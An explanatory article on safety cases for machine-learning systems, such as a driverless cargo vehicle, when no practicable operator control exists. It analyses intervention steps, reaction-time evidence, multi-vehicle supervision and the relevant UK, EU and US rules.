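# When operators have no practicable way to control a machine-learning system: causes, risk acceptance and requirements reviews

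## What an operator control is, and when none is practicable

Safety engineers can reduce the risk from a machine by changing the machine or by giving a person something to do when it goes wrong, such as pulling a brake, pressing a shutdown button or following a checklist for an engine fire. The second approach may not work for autonomous vehicles, drones and other systems built on machine learning, because often nobody sits at the controls and anyone monitoring remotely may be unable to help. The engineers who have to argue that such a system is safe must then account for the lack of an operator control.

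In this invented example, a driverless cargo vehicle carries supplies between a warehouse and a workshop on a military base. It travels at up to 20 kilometres an hour over roads and mown grass shared with pedestrians and lorries driven by soldiers. Its camera system uses machine learning to detect people, vehicles and obstacles. Engineers trained it on labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a person looks like. Nobody rides on board. One operator in a control room across the base watches four of these vehicles on screens and can command any of them to stop.

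### Hazards and controls on the cargo vehicle

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the standard that UK defence contracts apply to suppliers, describes it as an intermediate state, a useful term because someone may still be able to act before harm occurs. One hazard on the cargo vehicle is that it drives towards a person the camera system has not detected. The cause is whatever brings about that state, such as low sun dazzling the camera, too few training pictures of people kneeling, or a programmer's mistake. If the vehicle then hits the person, that is an accident.

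An operator control is an action or procedure by which an operator prevents a hazard from causing harm, or limits the harm. For example, a stop command from the control room is a preventive control, and the drill by which the operator sends an ambulance to the right corner of the base is a recovery control. Safety staff often show the two kinds on a bow-tie diagram, which the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), the current UK defence policy on risk assessments and safety cases, also recommends. The diagram has causes and preventive controls on the left, the moment when the hazard turns into an event in the middle, and recovery controls and consequences on the right.

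A design control, by contrast, is a feature built into the system that removes a hazard or reduces its risk without anyone having to act. The cargo vehicle might have a laser scanner that brakes for any solid object within a few metres, regardless of the camera system's output, or a governor that limits it to walking pace near the workshop.

Engineers generally prefer design controls. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Assessment and Safe Systems of Work* (2023) lists the types of control in the usual order of preference: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. A procedure for an operator is an administrative control, so it ranks fairly low. A missing operator control is therefore not always serious. If the laser scanner reliably stops the vehicle, the operator does not need to. It matters when the design controls leave a risk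 that the engineers had been counting on a person to deal with.

### Tolerable, ALARP and practicable

Before the cargo vehicle may run, its project team writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The Ministry of Defence asks for one when a system is too complex or novel for a single risk assessment. A duty holder, here the officer accountable for vehicle operations on the base, then signs to accept the remaining risk. Duty holders are legally accountable for that decision, and the 2023 standard lets only accountable persons make it, so a contractor who supplies the argument cannot accept the risk.

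Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026), those in charge of a defence activity can also pause or stop it once the risk is no longer acceptable. This power is not an operator control, because taking a fleet off the road the next day does not protect a person who is in front of a vehicle now.

The duty holder applies two tests. A risk is tolerable if it lies below the level that the responsible body refuses to accept whatever the benefit. Above that level the ministry makes exceptions only for circumstances such as combat or the saving of a life, and the 2023 standard otherwise requires further reduction irrespective of cost. A risk is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", when every further control would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. The Ministry of Defence warns that a high risk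 may remain even after a team has reduced it to ALARP. A small risk, for its part, fails the ALARP test if a cheap control would make it smaller still. (The policy is not perfectly tidy here. One paragraph treats a risk as tolerable, in most circumstances, once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, which is the ALARP test over again.)

The weighing behind ALARP goes back to a 1949 judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board, in which the Court of Appeal compared a risk with the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, a duty holder must adopt a measure unless that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure can be compulsory even when it costs more than it brings in. Spending £1 million is plainly disproportionate if it spares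 five workers bruised knees, but plainly not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people. There is no formula for cases between these extremes, and HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors decide them. HSE's guidelines for inspectors date from 2001 and are under review, though it does not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

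For most workplace risks, inspectors compare the controls in place with recognised good practice, and nobody does this calculation. A new technology may have no good practice to compare with, and HSE then expects duty holders to go back to first principles and weigh each further measure against the risk it would remove. This largely applies to the team behind the cargo vehicle.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for machine-learning systems at the consultancy Adelard for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, judge practicability by technical effort, benefit and cost. An operator control is therefore practicable if it is technically possible, works in the time available, and has a cost that is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, an attendant with a stop switch could walk beside each cargo vehicle, and might well be quick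 enough to prevent an injury. But this would add a salary per vehicle and remove most of the reason for buying driverless ones. Whether that cost is grossly disproportionate depends on how many injuries the attendant would prevent, and the team has to show its reasoning either way.

ALARP only requires a team to adopt controls that are reasonably practicable, so a team can leave out an impracticable operator control without failing the test. But the risk that the control would have removed remains, and the duty holder still has to conclude that the total risk is tolerable.

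### Where the problem got its name

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, which the team must answer or accept. The term comes from informal logic, where a rebutting defeater gives grounds for thinking a claim false and an undercutting defeater gives grounds only for doubting it. Bloomfield and colleagues gathered defeaters at workshops in 2020, where specialists from Adelard, the defence ministry, Dstl and industry brainstormed objections to the draft arguments. One defeater they list is "inability to identify practicable operator controls for ML". It challenges the claim that a system's safety requirements are valid, meaning that they would reduce the risk to a level that is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Bloomfield and colleagues suggest considering not deploying the system if nobody can demonstrate that its risk is tolerable and ALARP,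 or deploying it in a limited capacity to gain confidence.

The entry describes an inability to identify operator controls, which does not prove that none exist. A review with a better mix of people might find one, so the entry works most naturally as an undercutting defeater. It also came from a brainstorm among experienced engineers, which is good evidence of what they worry about but little evidence of how often those problems occur.

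Before the list, Bloomfield and colleagues remark that operational controls may be difficult without a human directly in the loop, and they give remote piloting of an autonomous vehicle as an example of what such a human would do. They do not explain why, but an ordinary lorry shows the reason. A person is in the loop when the system's ordinary operation depends on them. A lorry driver has to watch the road continuously to steer, so when somebody runs out, the driver is already looking, knows the speed and has a foot near the brake. Having a driver gave engineers this control with little extra design work, and it covered dangers that no one had thought to list. Without a driver, engineers have to design the view of the road, the alert, the command and the link that carries the command separately.

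Remote monitoring can supply some of this, but according to the same paper it would probably need trained staff and may not work in all situations. The paper also expects the loss to affect some hazards more than others. With no operator on board, physical hazards such as slipping in the rain arise less often, but fewer operational controls are available for hazards that come from the vehicle's behavior, such as misreading a waypoint.

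### Why machine learning makes it harder

Removing the driver does not by itself create the difficulty. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) cite the Docklands Light Railway in London as a long-standing autonomous system and say that such railways have good safety records. Barriers restrict access to the tracks and signalling controls train movements, so engineers can specify most of what a train has to do.

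Nobody can write down what a person looks like to a camera in every posture, uniform and kind of weather. Bloomfield and colleagues give this lack of a detailed specification as a reason for using machine learning in object recognition. Training pictures take the specification's place. Engineers can check the finished system against test pictures, but they cannot trace the requirement "detect people" to particular lines of code and inspect them. This makes an operator's procedure hard to write, because a procedure normally pairs a situation with an action, and no one can list the situations in which the camera system will go wrong. One successful run past a kneeling mechanic is also weak evidence that the next will succeed, since a slight change in the image can sometimes change the output sharply.

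A machine-learning component can also fail while every part of it works. Bloomfield and colleagues list failures within expected tolerances as a cause of failure, alongside bugs and biased data. Their example of a claim that developers might plausibly have made in 2021 is that a tracking system identifies 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. Such a system misses one in five of those pedestrians and still meets its specification. A better detector would miss fewer, but those misses would still be within tolerance. When a brake line leaks, the drop in pressure can trigger a warning lamp, and the operator can act. When a camera system mistakes a kneeling mechanic for a crate, the lens is clean, the computer is working and the software has run as written, so there is no fault to trigger a lamp.

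### Three situations under one phrase

Some assurance methods now account for cases where no person can usefully take over. McDermid and colleagues include a stage for systems that have left their operating limits (the places, speeds, weather and tasks they are approved for) when handing control back to a human operator would be impracticable or unethical. But "no practicable operator control" covers three quite different situations, and the cargo vehicle can encounter all of them on a single trip.

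Part of the vehicle's route runs between two steel hangars, where the radio link drops out for several seconds. The vehicle has no external stop button. If the camera system misses a mechanic there, the operator cannot intervene, however fast they react, because no operator control exists on that stretch.

On the open road the link is good and the stop command works, but some hazards appear too close for the operator to use it in time. Suppose, for example, a soldier steps out from behind a parked lorry eight metres ahead and the camera system fails to register it. At 20 kilometres an hour the vehicle covers 5.6 metres a second, and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes it about 3 metres to stop. The brakes therefore have to come on within roughly 0.9 seconds of the soldier's first step. In that time the picture must reach the control room, the operator must notice the soldier on one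 of four screens and press the button, and the command must travel back. The same button would be adequate for a fallen tree fifty metres ahead.

Further on, fog disrupts the camera system on a blind bend, and the vehicle begins to report obstacles that are not there. The operator has a working stop command and plenty of time to use it, but using it would not lower the risk. Stopping would leave the vehicle in fog on a bend that soldiers take at speed in lorries, and letting it continue slowly to the next lay-by may well be less dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for something like this in their discussion of hazard analysis, where they note that controls may introduce new failures and advise reviewing every control for such side effects.

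A radio mast or an outside stop button would create a control between the hangars. Halving the speed to 10 kilometres an hour would give the operator on the open road about 2.6 seconds instead of 0.9. None of these changes would make the bend a good place to stop. If the team rejects the mast as too expensive, the operator still has no control between the hangars, just as if nobody could build one, but the team must then argue to the duty holder that the expense was grossly disproportionate.

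A list of controls would be blank only for the stretch between the hangars. For the open road and the bend, the entry would be "operator stops vehicle". A reviewer would need the timings and a description of what happens after the vehicle stops to see that this control removes no risk.

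## Why an operator may be unable to intervene

The entry "operator stops vehicle" covers seven steps. Something must show the operator that the vehicle is in trouble (cue), and the operator must be looking at it (attention). The operator must then work out what is happening (diagnosis), choose what to do (decision) and have permission to do it (authority). The command must then reach the vehicle (command path), and the vehicle must react in a way that lowers the risk (response). People disagree about whether a system without a usable operator control should go into service, but they largely agree on how these steps fail.

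A failure at any step defeats the control. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all seven work together only about 70% of the time. In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control over the system for the action to have an effect. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

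### How each step fails

Machine learning makes it harder for an operator to get the cue to intervene, because a detector can miss a kneeling mechanic even when no part of it has malfunctioned. Engineers can have the detector output a confidence score, but the score may be high when the answer is wrong. If the camera system classifies the mechanic as a crate with 97% confidence, the operator sees nothing unusual on the screen.

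Silent failure predates machine learning. Much later work on the problem builds on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a cruise control that adds power as a brake starts to bind keeps the speed steady, so the driver notices nothing until the brake overheats. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but missed detections are among the least obvious failures.

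An operator who is not paying attention can miss even a clear cue. Bainbridge, citing laboratory vigilance studies from around 1950, argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The cargo vehicle's operator spends whole shifts watching four vehicles drive without incident, and each improvement to the vehicles means that even less happens during a shift.

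An operator who happens to look up at the right moment still has to work out what is happening. If a vehicle is slowing beside a parked lorry, for example, it may have detected someone behind the lorry, or it may have lost track of its own position and be about to swing out. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act within seconds of looking up has only minimal information.

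Opaque software makes diagnosis harder still. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aerospace, rail and automotive engineers, data rather than instructions essentially determines how a machine-learning component behaves. Neither the operator nor an engineer on the telephone can therefore work through the program line by line and find out why the vehicle slowed. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that black-box components lead to unknown performance in scenarios nobody has tested.

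Operators learn how a system tends to behave over time. After a month, the cargo vehicle's operator might know that it hesitates at puddles and handles parked lorries well. Then the supplier retrains the camera system on more pictures and sends out an update, after which the vehicle drives through puddles without hesitating but sometimes fails to react to traffic cones. Bainbridge observed that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so each update can make part of it wrong without the operator realising. Performance can also drift without an update, for example when the units on the base change to a uniform that was rare in the training pictures.

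Deciding whether to intervene involves a trade-off that training cannot remove. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the problem of telling a real signal from noise when the two overlap. If a shift has 100 doubtful moments and one involves a person the system has missed, an operator who stops the vehicle every time will catch that one but also make 99 needless stops, each of which delays a delivery and may surprise a lorry driver behind. An operator who waits for stronger evidence will make fewer needless stops but may miss the person. After a few weeks of needless stops and complaints from the workshop, most people would probably start to wait. Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty when engineers automate a decision because human judgement is not good enough for it. If the operator and the computer then disagree, it is unclear whose decision should stand, and she concluded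 that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

A rule or the system's design can deny an operator the authority to intervene. The base might require a sergeant's approval before anyone halts a vehicle carrying fuel, and the sergeant might be on another call. Or the vehicle's software might finish a turn before carrying out a stop command. Liu and Xu (2025), in their chapter *Human-controllable AI*, note that a design that blocks human decisions from taking effect undermines meaningful human control. The command path can also fail, for example where there is a gap in radio coverage between the hangars, or when the video freezes and a moving vehicle looks parked. These problems have little to do with machine learning, and a remotely operated crane could have them too.

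### Whether there is time to stop

Even if all seven steps work, they take time. A simple test shows whether a stop command can prevent a collision with something stationary ahead:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the vehicle's speed, t is the total delay before the brakes take hold, a is the braking deceleration and d is the distance to the obstacle. The first term is the distance the vehicle covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it needs to brake to a standstill. The control can prevent the collision only if their sum is no more than d.

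Suppose the cargo vehicle is travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) towards a kneeling mechanic 20 metres away, and that it brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a damp road. The video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the control room, the operator needs 2 seconds to notice the mechanic and 1 second to decide, and the command takes another 0.2 seconds. The vehicle covers 17.5 metres during this 3.5-second delay and another 3.1 metres while braking. It needs 20.6 metres to stop, 0.6 metres more than it has, so the operator cannot stop it in time.

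The vehicle would hit the mechanic at about 2.2 metres per second instead of 5, so the late stop would still make the injury less severe. A safety case could fairly include that benefit, but not a claim that the operator prevents the accident.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, especially to how soon the operator notices:

| Situation | Total delay | Distance needed | Stops within 20 m? |
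|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.5 s | 20.6 m | No |
| Operator is already watching this screen and notices in 1 s | 2.5 s | 15.6 m | Yes |
| Operator is busy with another vehicle and notices after 5 s | 6.5 s | 35.6 m | No |
| Wet grass halves the braking to 2 m/s² | 3.5 s | 23.8 m | No |

In the basic case, the operator accounts for 3 of the 3.5 seconds. A supplier's figure for "latency" often covers only transmission and so leaves out the operator's time. *End-to-End Teleoperated Driving Video Transmission Under 6G with AI and Blockchain* defines latency more fully, as the time from an event in front of the vehicle until the remote driver's reaction takes effect. This includes the reaction times of the human and the vehicle, though the paper's measurements cover only the video and the network. For the cargo vehicle, the video and the network together account for half a second.

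The distance d can also be shorter than it looks, because the operator normally expects the vehicle to brake by itself when it approaches a person. Suppose it usually starts to brake 10 metres away. Until it passes that point, a vehicle that has missed the mechanic looks the same as one that has detected him, so the operator has no reason to act. By then d is 10 metres, and the whole chain from video to brakes has to finish in about 1.4 seconds. The operator could avoid this only by stopping the vehicle every time it approached anyone, which would make it useless on a busy base.

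### What experiments show about reaction times

Most of the evidence on how quickly people intervene comes from drivers who must take back control of a partly automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from a warning, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. The study's 520 average times, from different groups and conditions, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

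Part of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. In studies that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with the long one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are not in a hurry check their mirrors and settle into their seats first, so a slow average in an easy scenario does not show that the drivers were incapable of acting faster. Other delays are harder to explain as a choice. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer. In a handful of studies, drivers took about 1.4 seconds longer after a purely visual warning than after a sound or a vibration.

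For the cargo vehicle to stop within 20 metres, noticing and deciding together must take less than about 2.9 seconds. A calculation using the average of 2.72 seconds leaves 0.8 metres to spare, but many responses are slower than the average. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, stress that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so designing for the mean puts slower drivers at risk. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 3.32 seconds on average in medium traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. Zhang and colleagues say that the outliers determine the risk of a collision and that nobody should use their averages to set a safe time budget.

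These numbers may also carry over poorly to real operation. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator know that something is likely to happen, and many of them go through it more than once. Drivers in the pooled studies responded one second faster the second time. A warning told the driver to take over in 486 of the 520 conditions, whereas a camera system that misses a mechanic gives no warning. Some participants never reacted at all, and the averages exclude them. All of this makes operators look faster than they would be after months of uneventful shifts.

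On the other hand, simulator studies can overestimate takeover times, because a simulated crash hurts nobody and participants may not hurry as they would on a road. Liang and colleagues found some support for this in records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, where drivers took 1.14 seconds on average. However, manufacturers' test drivers are usually there to watch the road, so this average is probably close to the best case.

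More recent evidence from ordinary roads shows that the time to collision can keep falling after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers, whose cars controlled speed and steering while the drivers supervised. It examines 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. Some of this is to be expected, because the study selected cases where the gap was already shrinking. But even where drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged. Drivers therefore need time to brake hard enough after they press the pedal, and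 the formula above doesn't allow for it.

Wang and Zhou also found that in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation disengaged. These drivers were in the car and could see the road, and many evidently stepped in without waiting for the system to hand over. This is good evidence of what an attentive driver on board can do, but it does not show how often drivers failed to take over when they should have, because the dataset includes only takeovers.

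### What distance and trust add

A remote operator has less information than a driver on board. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), a survey of people who drive cars remotely, 57.9% described braking as challenging. They get little physical feedback and find it hard to judge distance and speed on a screen. Drivers with more than 3,000 kilometres of remote experience said that braking becomes second nature, but an operator who only monitors the system and presses a stop button a few times a year will not get that practice.

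Delay makes remote steering worse, though researchers disagree on how much delay it takes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated robot with delays of 0 to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds, but brain recordings suggested that participants were already working harder between 100 and 200. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, tested 29 students on a simulated city route and found no significant loss of performance when the delay rose from 50 to 150 milliseconds. They recorded no crashes at 50 milliseconds and three at 150. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real increase.

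Both experiments held the delay constant, but the delay on a working radio link may vary. During a road trial in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the lag between a steering command and the car's response was mostly low but sometimes reached 750 milliseconds. The team considered the system safe only below 20 km/h, which is also the cargo vehicle's top speed. The cargo operator does not steer, so a delay does not disrupt a continuous task in the same way. It adds to t, and at 5 metres per second the vehicle travels another 3.75 metres in an extra 750 milliseconds.

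Operators can also fail because they trust the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for other information. For example, the software might draw a coloured box around every person it detects on the cargo vehicle's screens. The boxes help, but an operator who gets used to scanning them may overlook the mechanic if the software has not drawn a box around them.

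Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent. On some tasks the agent wrote correct code. On others it introduced either a defect that made the automatic checks fail or a silent defect that did not. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In the team's earlier interviews, one person recalled checking more carefully after an AI cited a nonexistent article, but the interviews did not establish how long such an effect lasts.

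The study was small, and reviewing code differs from watching a road. A software defect takes work to find, while a mechanic the system missed may be obvious to anyone who looks at the video. The coding result probably carries over best to tasks where the operator mainly sees the system's conclusions, such as a proposed route or a list of identified targets. However, the participants had far longer than three seconds to find the problem.

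### One operator and several vehicles

The cargo operator also has to divide their attention between four vehicles. Engineers often estimate how many machines one person can handle with a quantity called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it needs help. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of machines that can run unattended while the operator deals with one, and adding 1 counts the machine getting the attention. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) traces the basic ratio to Olsen and Wood, who had people assign goals to simulated robots in a search task. Adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, though the limit depends heavily on the task.

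If each cargo vehicle runs for 9 minutes on its own and then needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out is 9/3 + 1 = 4. But an operator with four vehicles spends all of every 12 minutes helping them, 3 minutes each, and has no time to watch for anything unexpected.

The formula also uses averages, which can make one operator's capacity look very large. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) estimates that one remote supervisor might cover between 18 and 66 automated vehicles on American highways, if the supervisor monitors them only while they merge. Averages are reasonable for planning staffing, but they do not show what happens when several vehicles merge at once.

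In practice, requests overlap. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes an experiment on remote control of automated vehicles at road works, in which operators handled one to four requests at a time. On average, requests went unattended for the shortest time when there was one and the longest when there were four. Differences between operators were also largest with four requests, so a manager could not assume that every operator would cope equally well.

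How often requests overlap depends on whether the vehicles need help independently of one another. Suppose each of the four cargo vehicles urgently needs help 5% of the time. If the causes are unrelated, two or more will need it at once only about 1.4% of the time, which a project team might accept. But the vehicles share the same weather, radio network and trained model. When fog settles on the base, all four camera systems may start to fail within minutes of each other. If an update causes the model to miss traffic cones, every vehicle gets that fault on the same morning. At such times, the chance of simultaneous faults is much higher than 1.4%. If all four vehicles need help and each takes 3 minutes, the last in the queue waits 9 minutes. When the problem is a person in the road, even a few seconds is too long to wait.

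Fan-out also assumes that a vehicle in trouble will signal for help. A vehicle that has mistaken the mechanic for a crate sends no request, so the formula treats it as safe to neglect. An operator with enough time to answer every request may therefore still miss the most serious failures.

### When stopping adds to the danger

The last of the seven steps is the response. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, suggest that a simple stop is not always the safest way for a system to fail, although people tend to assume that stopping is safe for a road vehicle. They cite a robotaxi that halted on streetcar tracks in San Francisco and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes, though nobody was hurt. They urge developers to work out what failing safely means in each situation.

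A late stop command can make a harmless situation dangerous. Suppose the cargo vehicle's route crosses a railway siding at a level crossing, and the operator sees an object on the road beyond it. The vehicle is 18 metres short of the rails when the object comes into view. If the operator commands a stop, with the same speed, delay and braking as before, the vehicle stops 20.6 metres further on, with its front 2.6 metres past the first rail. The operator cannot then move it off the track, because "stop" is their only command. Without that command, the vehicle would have cleared the track within a few seconds and could have stopped on the far side. To use the command safely, the operator would have to predict where the vehicle will be several seconds later while also working out what the object is.

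An aircraft leaves the operator even fewer options. A fixed-wing drone needs airspeed to stay up, so it cannot stop in midair, and cutting the engine only determines roughly where it comes down. A multirotor drone can hover, but only until the battery runs low. Bainbridge used an aircraft in flight as her example of a process that someone has to stabilise because nobody can simply shut it down.

Stabilising a machine by hand takes skill, and Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them. A former pilot who has spent a year monitoring drones may fly like a beginner, overcorrecting and then waiting to see what happens. The pilot usually has to take over after something has gone wrong, so the aircraft is probably harder to fly than usual.

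## The view that a system without usable operator controls should not be accepted

An operator control can fail at so many points that some people conclude nobody should put a system into service unless it has one that works. On this view, the cargo vehicle's duty holder would have to refuse to sign unless the operator could actually prevent harm, however good the vehicle's own brakes and sensors were.

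Supporters differ in how much control they require. Strict supporters want a usable operator control for every serious hazard, a standard the cargo vehicle does not meet between the hangars. More moderate supporters want at least one dependable way for a person to end the operation, and accept that this will come too late to prevent some accidents. Most existing rules require only the moderate standard.

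### The case for refusing

Design controls deal with hazards that somebody has thought of, but an operator can also respond to hazards that nobody anticipated. Suppose a tanker leaks aviation fuel across the cargo vehicle's route. The laser scanner does not brake for the puddle because it is flat, and the camera system treats it as wet road because the training pictures included no fuel spills. An operator who sees soldiers running away from the tanker can still press stop, even if no requirement mentions fuel.

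The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a set of recommendations for American military programmes, gives an example of a preset response that turned out badly. When an unmanned boat's steering cable snapped, the boat went into the safe state its designers had chosen for serious failures and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide's alternative is a remote shut-off switch, which would have left the boat adrift but would have let a person choose when to shut it down.

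The guide also asks designers of unmanned systems to build in redundant protection against failures that a human operator would have prevented on a manned system. Designers can do this for a steering cable but not for a failure they did not foresee, and a human operator is the only safeguard that does not depend on their having foreseen it.

This safeguard is more valuable because a learned component can make errors without signalling them. An operator watching the video did not learn from the detector's training images, so a mistake that the detector makes with high confidence may be obvious to the operator. Even an operator who misses most of these errors is useful. If the cargo vehicles pass 10,000 people a year and the camera system misses one in 1,000, an operator who catches three of the ten misses prevents three dangerous encounters. However, the operator and the detector are not fully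 independent, because both rely on the vehicle's cameras, which low sun can blind.

The remaining argument, developed mainly in the debate about weapons, is that someone must be answerable for what the system does. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, and the phrase entered United Nations talks on autonomous weapons the following year. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later developed a theory of meaningful human control with two conditions for holding a person responsible. The mechanism that produces the action must respond to reasons for and against acting, and the person must own that mechanism. A lorry driver who brakes for a pedestrian meets both conditions, but it is hard to say who meets them when the cargo vehicle fails to brake.

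Liu and Xu argue that keeping people in control at the critical stages provides a clear basis for allocating responsibility. Operators who can show that they carried out their reasonable duties can defend themselves when something goes wrong, and those who did not can be held accountable. If people give up control completely, responsibility becomes too ambiguous to hold anyone accountable. But Liu and Xu also report that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and vague. Two people can therefore both insist on meaningful human control and disagree about whether a stop button in a control room provides it.

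Bloomfield and colleagues suggest not deploying a system only where nobody can show that the overall risk is acceptable, so for them a missing operator control is not always a reason to refuse. A supporter of refusal might still point to an asymmetry in their table of defeaters. For a team that cannot find practicable design controls, the table lists adding a safety monitor and adding operator controls among the remedies, but it lists no substitute for a team that cannot find practicable operator controls. This may only reflect how a brainstorm went, since the paper elsewhere treats operational and design controls alike.

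### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the broadest legal duty of this kind. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or override an output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

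The Act requires suppliers to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the cargo vehicle even on a base inside the EU. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

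As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems on its list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so a supplier needs to check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is more detailed about moving machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. For machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", which covers control systems that use machine learning, it requires that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space, and that it be possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. The regulation does not specify who makes the correction or how quickly, so the duty might concern an engineer who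 repairs the software as well as an operator who has only a second to act.

Its rules on autonomous mobile machinery are stricter. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's movements, and alerts about dangerous situations that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

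The regulation excludes machinery built specially for military purposes. But suppose the manufacturer of the cargo vehicle sells a civilian version to a factory in Rotterdam for use in its private yard. If the radio link drops out between two buildings, the supervisor cannot see or stop the vehicle, and the factory would probably have to fix the link or keep the vehicle off that stretch. Even then, the supervisor would get no alert if the camera system failed to detect a person.

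### The American precepts for unmanned systems

The Department of Defense guide covers military systems, which both European laws leave out. It updates a 2007 guide and consists of short recommendations called precepts, some for programme managers, some for operation (OSP) and some for design (DSP). They do not bind anyone as law does, though programmes should document each deviation and have it approved. Four precepts bear most directly on operator control:

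| Precept | What it recommends | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| OSP-9 | The operator can take control of the system | "as appropriate and feasible" |
| OSP-10 | The operator can abort the mission | "if appropriate and feasible" |
| OSP-11 | The operator can disable learning mode | None |
| DSP-8 | The design includes an abort function that puts the system into a safe state | None in the precept, but "if possible" in its rationale |

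In this guide, an operator is always a human, while a "control entity" is any human or software with permission to command the system. The three operational precepts use the term "operator", so a supervisory program cannot satisfy them. Where software is in charge, the operator should be able to order it to abort.

OSP-9 concerns manual control, such as an override switch or remote driving, in the event of a security breach, degraded functions or physical damage. A camera system that fails to detect a kneeling mechanic while working normally fits none of these cases, although the examples also include regaining control of a system that is behaving abnormally. The cargo vehicle's operator can only command a stop, so the vehicle does not meet OSP-9 unless the team can argue that remote driving would be inappropriate or infeasible.

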